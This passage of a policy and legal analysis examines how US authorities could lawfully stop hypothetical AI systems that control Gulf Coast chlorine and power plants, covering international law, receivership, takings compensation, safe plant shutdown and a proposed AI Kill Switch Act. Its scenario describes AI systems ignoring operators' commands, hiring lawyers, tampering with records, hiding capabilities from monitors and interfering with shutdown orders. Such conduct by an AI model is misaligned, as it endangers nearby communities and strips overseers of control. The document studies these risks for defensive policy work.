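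| Direct order under a CLOUD Act agreement | Data from a communications or cloud provider | Days or weeks | Covers only the UK and Australia |
| Mutual legal assistance | Searches, seizures, testimony, frozen accounts | 6 to 24 months; sometimes days in an emergency | Often requires conduct that is a crime in both countries |
| UN cybercrime convention | Similar help from a wider group of countries | Unavailable until it takes effect | Too few ratifications |

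Mutual legal assistance is the formal route for getting evidence from another country. One country's justice ministry sends a request to another's, which passes it to local police or a judge. A 2014 Council of Europe assessment found that requests for computer evidence normally took 6 to 24 months. The requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries could also be a problem in version C, where there may be no human with criminal intent.

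The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main cybercrime treaty, has about 80 members. Each must have a contact point that answers at any hour, and a member can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. US officials should send preservation requests first, because the AI systems could delete their logs stored abroad. Article 32 lets investigators read data stored in another member country if the person with lawful authority over it agrees. The owners in version B might be able to give that consent, but their consent would not let investigators switch anything off.

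The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they store abroad. Under agreements with the UK and Australia, US officials can also send orders directly to providers there. They could use these orders to get data from a cloud company in either country that rented computers to the group.

The UN cybercrime convention would extend cooperation well beyond the Budapest members. It covers evidence sharing, extradition and legal assistance, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it, according to VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*. By October 2026, 95 countries had signed, according to a Russian official quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), but ratification has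 been much slower. Vietnam was only the second or third country to ratify, in April, and in late September its deputy foreign minister was still urging others to ratify faster, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026). The convention was therefore almost certainly not in force in December.

Willing governments can act much faster once they have prepared. In a three-day joint operation in May 2024, police forces in Europe and North America took down more than 100 servers that criminals used to spread malicious software. Each force worked in its own country under its own warrants. The same method would suit the Gulf group's foreign data centres, but the investigation behind the 2024 operation took far longer than the operation itself.

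### Self-defence against a group that is not a state

If the host government refused to help, some officials would probably ask about military action. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", without specifying who the attacker must be.

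The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has been cautious about treating attacks by non-state actors as grounds for self-defence. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. It accepted that armed bands could commit one if a state sent them or was substantially involved. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, it described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another.

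*Congo v. Uganda* (2005) was a closer test because rebels had attacked Uganda from Congolese territory. The court found that Congo was not responsible for the attacks and rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence. It declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Judges Simma and Kooijmans wrote in separate opinions that a state should be able to do so.

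Governments have gone further than the court. The day after the September 11 attacks, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in Resolution 1368, without attributing the attacks to any state. When the United States began bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014, it told the council that a state may defend itself if the government of the territory is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from there. The law professor Ashley Deeks had proposed conditions for this doctrine in 2012, including that the victim state should normally ask for the host state's consent first and assess its capacity to deal with the threat.

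The main objection is that the state that wants to use force decides for itself whether the host has done enough. Mexico and Brazil have raised concerns at the UN about this use of Article 51. Olivier Corten, a Belgian law professor, argues that too few states have endorsed the doctrine to make it law. Germany and Belgium also fought the Islamic State in Syria, but on the narrower ground that the Syrian government had lost control of the territory. That ground would not apply to a functioning government that refused to close a data centre.

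The United States would probably rely on the doctrine anyway, and would have some support. But the doctrine deals only with the host state's lack of consent. Force would still require an armed attack or, on the American view, an imminent one. The Gulf group has attacked nobody, and a host state's refusal to help is not an attack.

### Whose act it is if the attacker is software

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the standard rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and agencies, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), it required instructions or effective control over the particular operation, not just general support.

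These rules assume that a person or an organisation acted, and lawyers would treat software as the tool of whoever used it. If a host state's army directed the AI systems, the systems' acts would count as the state's. If the state had only registered the holding company and collected its taxes, it would not be responsible for what the systems did. It could become responsible later by adopting their conduct as its own. The ICJ found that Iran had done this when its government approved the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, which militants had seized in 1979.

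In version C, the rules on state responsibility might therefore not attribute an attack to anyone. The law is unsettled on whether it could still be an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the ICJ rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran partly because the United States had not shown that Iran specifically targeted American ships. A host state could cite that decision and describe a deadly release of chlorine as an industrial accident. The United States could answer that the *Nicaragua* test depends on scale and effects, and that people in the path of the gas need protection whether or not the release was deliberate. That answer is stronger if the AI systems have made a threat first.

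### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

A host state that did not direct the AI systems could still break the law by doing nothing. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Albania knew of mines in its waters and did not warn British warships, two of which struck them. The ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

The host meets this duty by making a reasonable effort, even if the effort fails. The duty applies only if the host knows about the danger, or has good reason to know, and can do something about it. US officials should therefore send the host government their evidence in writing, along with the data centre's address and an offer of technical help. The host could not then easily claim ignorance or lack of means.

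States disagree about how far the duty applies to computers. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by independent experts to international law on cyber operations, treats it as binding when an operation has serious adverse consequences. In 2015 UN members endorsed only a voluntary norm against knowingly allowing cyberattacks from their territory. A host state would emphasise that the norm is voluntary. But if commands from its territory threatened a town with poisonous gas, the older cases on physical harm would support the American position.

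### Countermeasures and necessity

If the host breached this duty, the United States could take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal but are allowed in response to another state's breach. For example, it could suspend an air traffic treaty or stop a payment it owed the host government. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. A state should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, but it may skip the offer if it must act urgently to protect its rights.

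States direct countermeasures at other states because companies such as the Gulf group generally owe no duties to foreign governments under international law. But a remote operation that shut down the group's servers could qualify as a countermeasure against the host state, since it would infringe that state's sovereignty. American lawyers would have to prove that the host state had breached international law, not just that the AI was dangerous.

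Necessity does not require anyone to have done wrong, so it is a better fit for software with no human behind it. A state can plead necessity only if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, and most lawyers doubt that it can excuse any use of force on another state's territory. The state that pleads necessity may still have to pay compensation.

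The best precedent is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged oil tanker, in March 1967. The ship ran aground off Cornwall and began leaking oil. After other methods failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Much like the Gulf group, the ship was private, dangerous and not acting for any government. However, it was a wreck outside British territorial waters, while the group is a working business on another country's soil.

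The ICJ was stricter in the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube because of possible environmental damage, and the court found that the danger was too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to respond. A US plea of necessity would face the second objection if the United States could protect the Gulf Coast by disconnecting the chlorine plant at home. A state that contributed to the danger cannot plead necessity, so the host might also point out that an American company had built the model.

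### The Islamic State's oil fields

The Islamic State is the closest precedent for a non-state actor with an industrial base. By late 2014 it held most of the oil fields in eastern Syria and several in Iraq. A World Bank working paper used satellite measurements of burning gas to estimate the fields' output at 56,000 barrels a day in the second half of 2014, 35,000 in 2015 and 16,000 in 2016. In December 2015 a senior US Treasury official put the group's oil income at up to $40 million a month, or about $1.3 million a day, which is a sixth of what the Gulf group takes in.

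The Security Council first targeted the buyers of the Islamic State's oil. In February 2015 it adopted Resolution 2199, which required states to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from trading oil with the group and to report any seizure of its oil within 30 days. The resolution was legally binding, but many of the buyers were local traders whom no outside government could easily reach. Some of the oil ended up with the Syrian government, which was fighting the group.

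The United States and its allies started bombing small refineries in September 2014, but workers often repaired the damage quickly. In October 2015 they began a larger campaign against tanker trucks and equipment that was harder to replace. On 16 November they destroyed 116 trucks near the Syrian town of Abu Kamal, about 45 minutes after dropping leaflets that told the drivers to run. Output fell by more than half in 2016. It is hard to separate the effect of the bombing from the effects of lost territory and ageing equipment, especially since output had already fallen by more than a third before that year.

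Civilians also suffered. Many of the truck drivers were traders with no military role, and some of the fuel went to bakeries, water pumps and hospital generators. In June 2015, when fuel deliveries to rebel-held northern Syria stopped, hospitals there warned that they might have to close. As larger refineries shut down, people boiled crude oil in makeshift ones, which polluted the land and made workers ill.

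The comparison fails on the most important legal point, because the Islamic State had already killed large numbers of people and was fighting a war. Iraq had also asked for help. The Islamic State had seized the oil fields by force, while the Gulf group owns its plants. An air strike on a chlorine plant could release the gas. The oil case is more useful as a practical guide. Binding sanctions did not stop local buyers who needed the fuel, and damage to industrial equipment was temporary while skilled workers could repair it.

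### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council could overcome a host state's refusal because UN members must carry out its binding decisions. It would first have to find a threat to international peace under Chapter VII of the Charter. The threat can be non-military, as when the council found in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace.

The council could then order the host to close the data centre, require every member to freeze the group's assets, or cut off its communications. Article 41 permits interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The council has long imposed sanctions on non-state actors, including al-Qaeda. If non-military measures were inadequate, it could authorise force.

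A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members: the United States, the UK, France, Russia and China. When they agree, the council can act quickly. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the council demanded its withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions four days later.

Compliance can take much longer. In March 1992 the council ordered Libya to meet demands to surrender two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and imposed sanctions. Libya handed them over in April 1999. A host state that valued the Gulf group's taxes might hold out for months, and sanctions would not work in time to stop a chlorine release.

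The council can also express support for an operation without authorising it. In November 2015 it called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the Islamic State in the territory the group held, but did not invoke Chapter VII. States that bombed the Islamic State in Syria continued to rely on self-defence as their legal basis. A similar resolution on the Gulf group would help politically, but would not make an unlawful operation lawful.

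### NATO consultation and collective defence

The United States could bring the case to NATO under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, which lets any member call for consultations if it believes its security is under threat. In September 2025 the allies held such a meeting on the day Poland reported Russian drones in its airspace. In the Gulf case they could compare intelligence and agree on what to tell the host state, but Article 4 gives them no new powers over the group.

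Article 5, on collective defence, requires an armed attack. NATO has used it only once, after September 11. The allies agreed on 12 September 2001 that it would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and on 2 October, after American officials presented evidence, they confirmed that it had. That condition would be hard to meet in version C, because the AI systems run on the Gulf Coast.

NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5. Even if one did, each ally would decide what help it considers necessary. An ally could send engineers or generators instead of aircraft, and those would probably be more useful in a blackout.

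### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' short texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The White House gave no start date. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information the two sides would share.

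The governments have made little visible progress since then. On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the related dialogue, and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government is known to have announced that the channel is working. When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The leaders expected to meet again at the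 G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Gulf group would not meet either test until it gained such access or caused such harm.

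China has some of the groundwork. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a 2025 national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Response guidelines from the same year divide incidents involving generative AI into four severity levels. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but California requires large developers to report, within 24 hours, incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Gulf group runs AI systems but does not develop them, so it might not have to report.

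If the holding company were Chinese, the channel would let US officials give Beijing their evidence and ask for help within hours. It would be just as useful for preventing misunderstanding, because a sudden American operation against servers in China could look like the start of a wider attack. The channel would not oblige China to act. With any other host country, officials would have to use its embassy or an existing military line.

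### If the host state refuses to act

Suppose the holding company in version C is in a country outside NATO, where a data centre has a copy of the AI. The host government considers the company lawful, taxes it and refuses to intervene.

The United States should begin with domestic measures. Without the host country's permission, it can block the parent company's property, ask a court for a receiver, and cut the links between the foreign data centre and the American plants. At the same time, the State Department should send the host country its evidence, offer engineers and set a deadline for a reply. This would build the record for any later claim that the host country had knowingly failed to act.

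| What the copy abroad does | What the United States could do without consent | What would probably stay illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Manages the parent's shares and contracts | Sanctions and diplomatic pressure | Any physical operation in the host country |
| Sends harmful commands to the Gulf plants | Cut the links at home; take countermeasures if the host knew and could have helped | Air strikes or a raid |
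| Is about to cause a chlorine release that nobody can stop at home | Arguably a remote shutdown, as a matter of necessity | Air strikes or a raid, unless an imminent armed attack justifies self-defence |
| Carries out an attack that kills many people and can repeat it | Self-defence, on the American view | Force beyond what is needed to end the threat |

A remote shutdown is the most realistic operation in the third row, and states disagree about whether it would need a legal justification. France considers that a cyberattack on systems in its territory may violate its sovereignty. The UK does not accept that international law has a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, although it agrees that a state may not coerce another in its internal affairs. The United States would therefore have a better legal argument if the operation stopped only the Gulf group's machines and damaged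 nothing that the host's hospitals or banks used.

Even a limited operation can provoke the country where it takes place. In 2000 FBI agents obtained two Russian hackers' passwords and used them to copy data from computers in Russia without the Russian government's permission. An American judge allowed the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service accused one of the agents of hacking. Shutting down a data centre is much more serious, and the host state could respond with countermeasures of its own if it thought the operation was illegal. The engineers on the Gulf Coast should have manual control of the chlorine plant before anyone interferes with the servers abroad, because the copy of the AI there might be able to send a final command.

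## Keep the measures lawful, run the plants safely and hand them back

Lawsuits would follow within days if officials took control of the Gulf plants. The AI systems could not sue in their own names, but they could hire a law firm by email and pay it from the company's account. A judge can require lawyers to prove who hired them. In version B, the owners could appoint new directors, who could dismiss the firm. In version C, the operating agreement might leave every decision to the AI systems, so the firm's instructions might be valid even though no human gave them.

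### Who could go to court

People who have suffered losses themselves would find it easier to sue, because a federal court generally requires a concrete injury that the challenged measure caused and that a ruling could remedy.

| Who might sue | Likely complaint | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The government took or damaged the plants | The claim usually belongs to the company, not its shareholders |
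| Lenders | Their mortgage on a plant lost its value | A late payment is not enough |
| Workers | They lost jobs or wages | The company usually owes the wages, not the government |
| Customers | Deliveries stopped | The government rarely has to pay for a lost contract |
| States and campaign groups | An agency exceeded its powers | They must show an injury of their own |

Lenders have a better claim to compensation than customers. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court required payment when the government destroyed suppliers' liens on unfinished boats. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), it denied compensation to a buyer who lost a cheap steel contract when the government requisitioned the mill's output.

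State officials and campaign groups led the challenge to the Energy Department's orders for the Campbell coal plant. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Team to Argue Before Federal Appeals Court Challenging DOE Order* (2026) calls the emergency false and a pretext. These challenges are slow. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to an August 2025 order in January 2026, after the order had expired. The court ruling against the first Campbell order came after about 16 months, while the steel companies defeated Truman's seizure in less than eight weeks.

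A receiver has more protection from lawsuits than an agency does. Anyone who wants to sue a receiver usually needs permission from the court that appointed it, unless the complaint is about how the receiver runs the business.

### Notice, hearings and secret evidence

The company would have a right to know why the government was acting. In 2012 Ralls, an American corporation with two Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy site. On the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) that judges could review the procedure that led to the president's decision, but not his security judgment. Ralls owned the projects under state law, so the government should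 have told it about the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

Ralls had met officials during the review, but Ropes & Gray (2014) explains that this was not enough because the company never had a chance to answer the committee's actual concerns. The government could keep classified evidence secret but had to disclose the unclassified evidence. The trial judge later ordered CFIUS to disclose the unclassified record, consider a written reply and send the president a new recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The litigation gave Ralls a fairer procedure but did not return its wind farms.

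The decision would help the American subsidiaries in version C, because they own the plants under state law even though their parent is foreign. It would not necessarily delay an urgent measure. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let officials destroy spoiled food first and justify it afterwards. Officials facing a chlorine leak could also act first, but should offer a hearing within days.

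Anything officials send to the company, including the names of workers who reported that commands were ignored, might reach the AI systems. A judge can order that only the company's lawyers see such details. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. Officials should still build their case on plant logs and sworn statements, which are mostly unclassified and easier to defend on appeal.

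### How closely judges would read the statutes

Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's reasoning can still persuade them, especially if it has been consistent for a long time. If Congress has given the agency discretion, judges decide how far that discretion extends. They still defer much more to an agency's findings of fact.

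In the Campbell case, which concerned an emergency power, a government lawyer told the appeals court that the energy secretary decides whether an emergency exists and is "not required to wait for a blackout", S&P Global reports. The judges did not require a blackout, but they defined an emergency themselves and found that the order did not meet their definition. Michigan had argued that the Energy Department had previously delayed plant retirements only when the utility or a local public body asked, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*. Officials in the Gulf case should therefore get a written request from the grid operator or the state before using a power in a new way.

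They should also justify the order for each plant separately. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge in Louisiana blocked the measure because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. As Perez recounts, the department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the original order. A Gulf agency that lost in court could likewise try again with better evidence. Mistakes can still do economic damage. Rigs left the Gulf during the dispute, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

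### When control of a plant is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and running someone else's plant usually counts as a taking. In May 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. According to FindLaw's text of *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government made mine officials act as its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property!" All nine justices agreed that this was a taking, but they disagreed about how much compensation the government owed.

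Pewee's mine lost $36,128.96 under government control. A lower court awarded the company only $2,241.26, mainly for extra wages that a wartime labour board had recommended, and the Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. Four of the five justices thought that a government which runs a business should bear the business's losses, as any owner would. Justice Reed, the fifth, would have charged the government only for losses it caused, so the broader rule did not have a majority.

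The government may not owe compensation when it only orders work to stop. In 1942 it ordered nonessential gold mines to close. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied their owners compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. An EPA order to shut down the chlorine plant would probably fall under that decision.

Officials could not avoid paying by calling their control "regulation". The U.S. government made that argument after running a trucking company during the Second World War. A claims commission rejected it and awarded the company a fair rent, because the government's actual possession and control had deprived the company of its right to decide how to use its facilities. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the decision in *Commissioner v. Gillette Motor Transport* (1960).

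Receivership would probably cost taxpayers much less than a presidential seizure. A receiver normally runs a business for the benefit of the company and its creditors, so the company keeps any profit and pays the costs.

Blocking is usually not a taking because the owner keeps title, the government does not use the property and the freeze is meant to be temporary. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a federal appeals court denied compensation to a man whose stock options expired while sanctions prevented him from exercising them. An IEEPA order that put federal managers in charge of the power plant would look much more like the taking in *Pewee Coal*.

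### What six months at the power plant might cost

Suppose the government seizes only the power plant and runs it for 182 days. The plant is worth $900 million and would last another 30 years. Each day before the seizure, it took in $1.1 million and spent $600,000 on gas and $150,000 on other running costs. Under manual control it produces half as much power and needs another $300,000 a day for engineers, guards and equipment. These figures are assumptions, not market estimates.

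One way to compensate the owners is to pay them a fair rent. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this method in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), for an Omaha laundry that the Army had used for more than three years. The rent covered taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the value of the laundry's physical assets. The owners also received money for unusual damage to the machinery. The other method, from *Pewee Coal*, is to repay the loss from running the business.

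| Fair rent | $ million | Operating loss | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% yearly return on the plant's value | 36 | Electricity sales | 100.1 |
| Depreciation | 15 | Gas | −54.6 |
| Taxes and insurance, at 2% a year | 9 | Ordinary running costs | −27.3 |
| Damage beyond normal wear | 5 | Extra staff and equipment | −54.6 |
| **Sum owed** | **65** | **Sum owed** | **36.4** |

Reed and the four other justices would calculate the same operating loss here, because the plant made money before the seizure. If it had already been losing $50,000 a day, Reed would have left the company to bear that part of the loss, about $9 million.

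If the government charged its running costs to the company's accounts, the company might claim both sums, about $101 million in total, because a tenant pays rent and also bears its own losses. The government should therefore pay the running costs directly and owe only the rent and repairs. In version C, it could pay the money into court until someone proved a right to it. A claim for compensation would not normally stop the seizure.

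### Why nobody can simply switch the plants off

A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in balance. If an operator cuts the power or closes a valve without accounting for that balance, the plant may release the gas that the shutdown was meant to contain. Perez calls the safe alternative a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators follow written procedures to bring the process to a safe state in a fixed order. When a court stops dangerous work under the federal workplace safety law, it must let enough people stay on site to shut the process down in a "safe and orderly manner".

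Most chlorine plants make the gas by passing an electric current through salt water. To shut a plant down, operators would generally cut that current first, while the compressors kept drawing off the gas and the scrubbers stayed ready to absorb any leak. They would then close off the pipes and storage tanks. Cutting power to the whole site could stop the compressors and scrubbers too.

The power plant's operators would reduce its output gradually before disconnecting it, to give the grid operator time to replace the 900 MW. Afterwards, they would keep the hot turbine shaft turning slowly, often for a day or more, to stop it from bending. The oil pumps must keep running during that time.

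When an alarm sounds in a plant, an operator responds. If that fails, sensors trigger an automatic shutdown, and relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection. The safety controllers that carry out the shutdown run on software, so they can also be a target. Perez describes Triton, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Gulf engineers should check the safety controllers before relying on them.

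People can also misread a working alarm. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar fault while toxic gas was escaping, and four workers died. If the AI systems had interpreted the Gulf plants' alarms for years, the remaining operators would be out of practice at it.

Purchase orders and commands that the AI systems have already sent may still take effect after the systems are stopped. Engineers would also have to find and cancel these before suppliers or equipment acted on them.

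### The receiver's first week

When the government took over the coal mines and the Omaha laundry, it kept experienced managers in place. The Gulf receiver could keep the workers but would have to replace the AI systems that managed them.

| Need | What the receiver should do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified operators | Guarantee wages, staff every shift and borrow experts from similar plants | Too few workers have recent experience of running the plant by hand |
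| Manual control | Test each critical valve, switch and alarm with an operator present | Some equipment responds only to software |
| Clean control software | Reload it from the supplier's original copies and issue new passwords | The backups contain the AI systems' changes |
| Fuel | Confirm gas deliveries in writing and secure diesel for emergency pumps | A supplier doubts the receiver's authority |
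| Insurance | Add the receiver to existing policies or obtain temporary cover | A policy excludes government action or a change of control |
| Preserved evidence | Copy logs, computer memory and control settings, and record who handled them | Repairs erase the proof of what the AI systems did |

Installing clean software on a plant's controllers may erase evidence. Engineers could avoid most of this loss by installing replacement controllers and storing the old ones. In an emergency, they should make the plant safe first and record everything they change.

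Even after the chlorine plant stops, the receiver should keep operators and backup power there for as long as any chlorine remains. Stopped equipment can still be dangerous. In July 2013 an oil train was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut off the engine, which also cut the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died.

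### Restart, return or sale

Expiry dates make officials reconsider a measure, but officials can keep renewing it, as they have for the Campbell plant. A Gulf order should list what the company must do to regain control, and a judge should review the company's progress on fixed dates.

Aviation offers a good model. After two crashes, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. Perez notes that the order set no date for the aircraft's return. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft could fly again only after specified changes. The Commerce Department also restored access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in stages, starting with a list of approved organisations (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

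Independent engineers should confirm that operators at the Gulf plants can override every automatic command and shut the plants down safely without the AI systems. Named people should hold the passwords and have authority over payments. The plants could restart one at a time, with the AI systems limited to advice until the operators had passed several unannounced drills.

In version A, the owner could take the plants back after accepting these conditions. In version B, the owners could return through new directors once they had changed any operating agreement that left them powerless. In version C, a foreign parent that never found a responsible human might lose the plants in a sale. A federal receiver who sells land privately needs the court's approval, three appraisals and a price of at least two-thirds of the appraised value. The proceeds would first pay creditors, and the rest would belong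 to the parent, though sanctions could keep the parent's share in a blocked account. The sale should exclude the old AI systems' access to the controls.

### Limits on emergency powers, and the danger of acting too late

Kevin Frazier, who wrote the Cato Institute's proposals on governors' emergency powers, wants legislatures to limit those powers before an AI emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergencies to 21 days without legislative approval. Frazier argues that such reforms came too late and became partisan because governors had already used the powers.

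Frazier would require independent findings, a 14-day limit, and a new vote and new evidence for each renewal. Legislatures would also specify which powers a governor could use, and these would not include suspending unrelated laws or commandeering property.

These limits would protect the Gulf group's owners from a governor who exaggerated the danger, but a narrow trigger may delay action until it is too late. Perez warns that evidence may become scarcer as the danger grows, because a capable system could tamper with the records or avoid actions that people would notice. If the law required a blackout or a chlorine release before officials could act, they would have to wait for the harm they were trying to prevent.

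Officials should therefore need stronger evidence for measures that interfere more with the owner's property. A credible report of ignored commands should be enough for an inspection, an order to preserve records or a supervised drill. Officials should need much stronger evidence to take over a plant, such as the operators failing that drill. Independent engineers could verify that result before anyone was hurt.

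## Judge the laws proposed to fill the gaps

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several laws for stopping dangerous AI systems, but Congress had enacted none of them. Most target the companies that develop the most powerful models. The Gulf group is a customer of such a company, so whom each proposal covers matters a great deal.

### What was missing when nothing stopped an AI system

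The best evidence on what a new law should fix comes from Perez's review of the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had registered beforehand.

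He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. Of these, 972 (about 80%) involved no stop. Companies, agencies and courts were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and a technical cut-off inside the system caused the other 32.

In 632 of the incidents without a stop, a stop had been possible, but either the legal authority or the technology for it was missing. Authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. Technical gaps were more common, however, for autonomous systems that caused physical harm, where Perez counted 22 technical gaps and 2 legal ones. The Gulf group's AI systems belong in that category, so a power to order a shutdown would achieve little there unless the law also required equipment that could carry it out.

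The study can't show how often AI systems in general are stopped, because quiet, successful stops rarely get reported. Its figures for autonomous systems come mostly from vehicles and robots, not industrial plants. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five. His coding rules counted harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, which raises the overall share of incidents attributed to legal gaps but has less effect on the figures for physical harm.

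Perez's survey of forty governance instruments understates the United States' power to stop a physically dangerous operation because it leaves out laws that are not specifically about AI, such as those giving the EPA emergency powers over a chlorine plant. Seven of the instruments have binding stopping provisions: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law makes a developer revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output, which would not help at a power plant.

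### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its link to the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would give the secretary of homeland security 90 days from enactment to write rules for covered companies. Each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the system down.

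The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and finding that one of these incidents had occurred:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
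- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by disobeying instructions at critical infrastructure.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a graduated framework, from slowing a system to shutting it down fully. The bill's text is weaker because it would only require the secretary to consider including such a framework in the rules. The framework's options include disabling one capability and moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

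The secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat this duty for emergency orders. It should, because stopping the Gulf group's AI before workers control the chlorine valves would be dangerous.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. In the Gulf case, the notice would go to the AI systems, so the developer should suspend the group's account before sending the notice.

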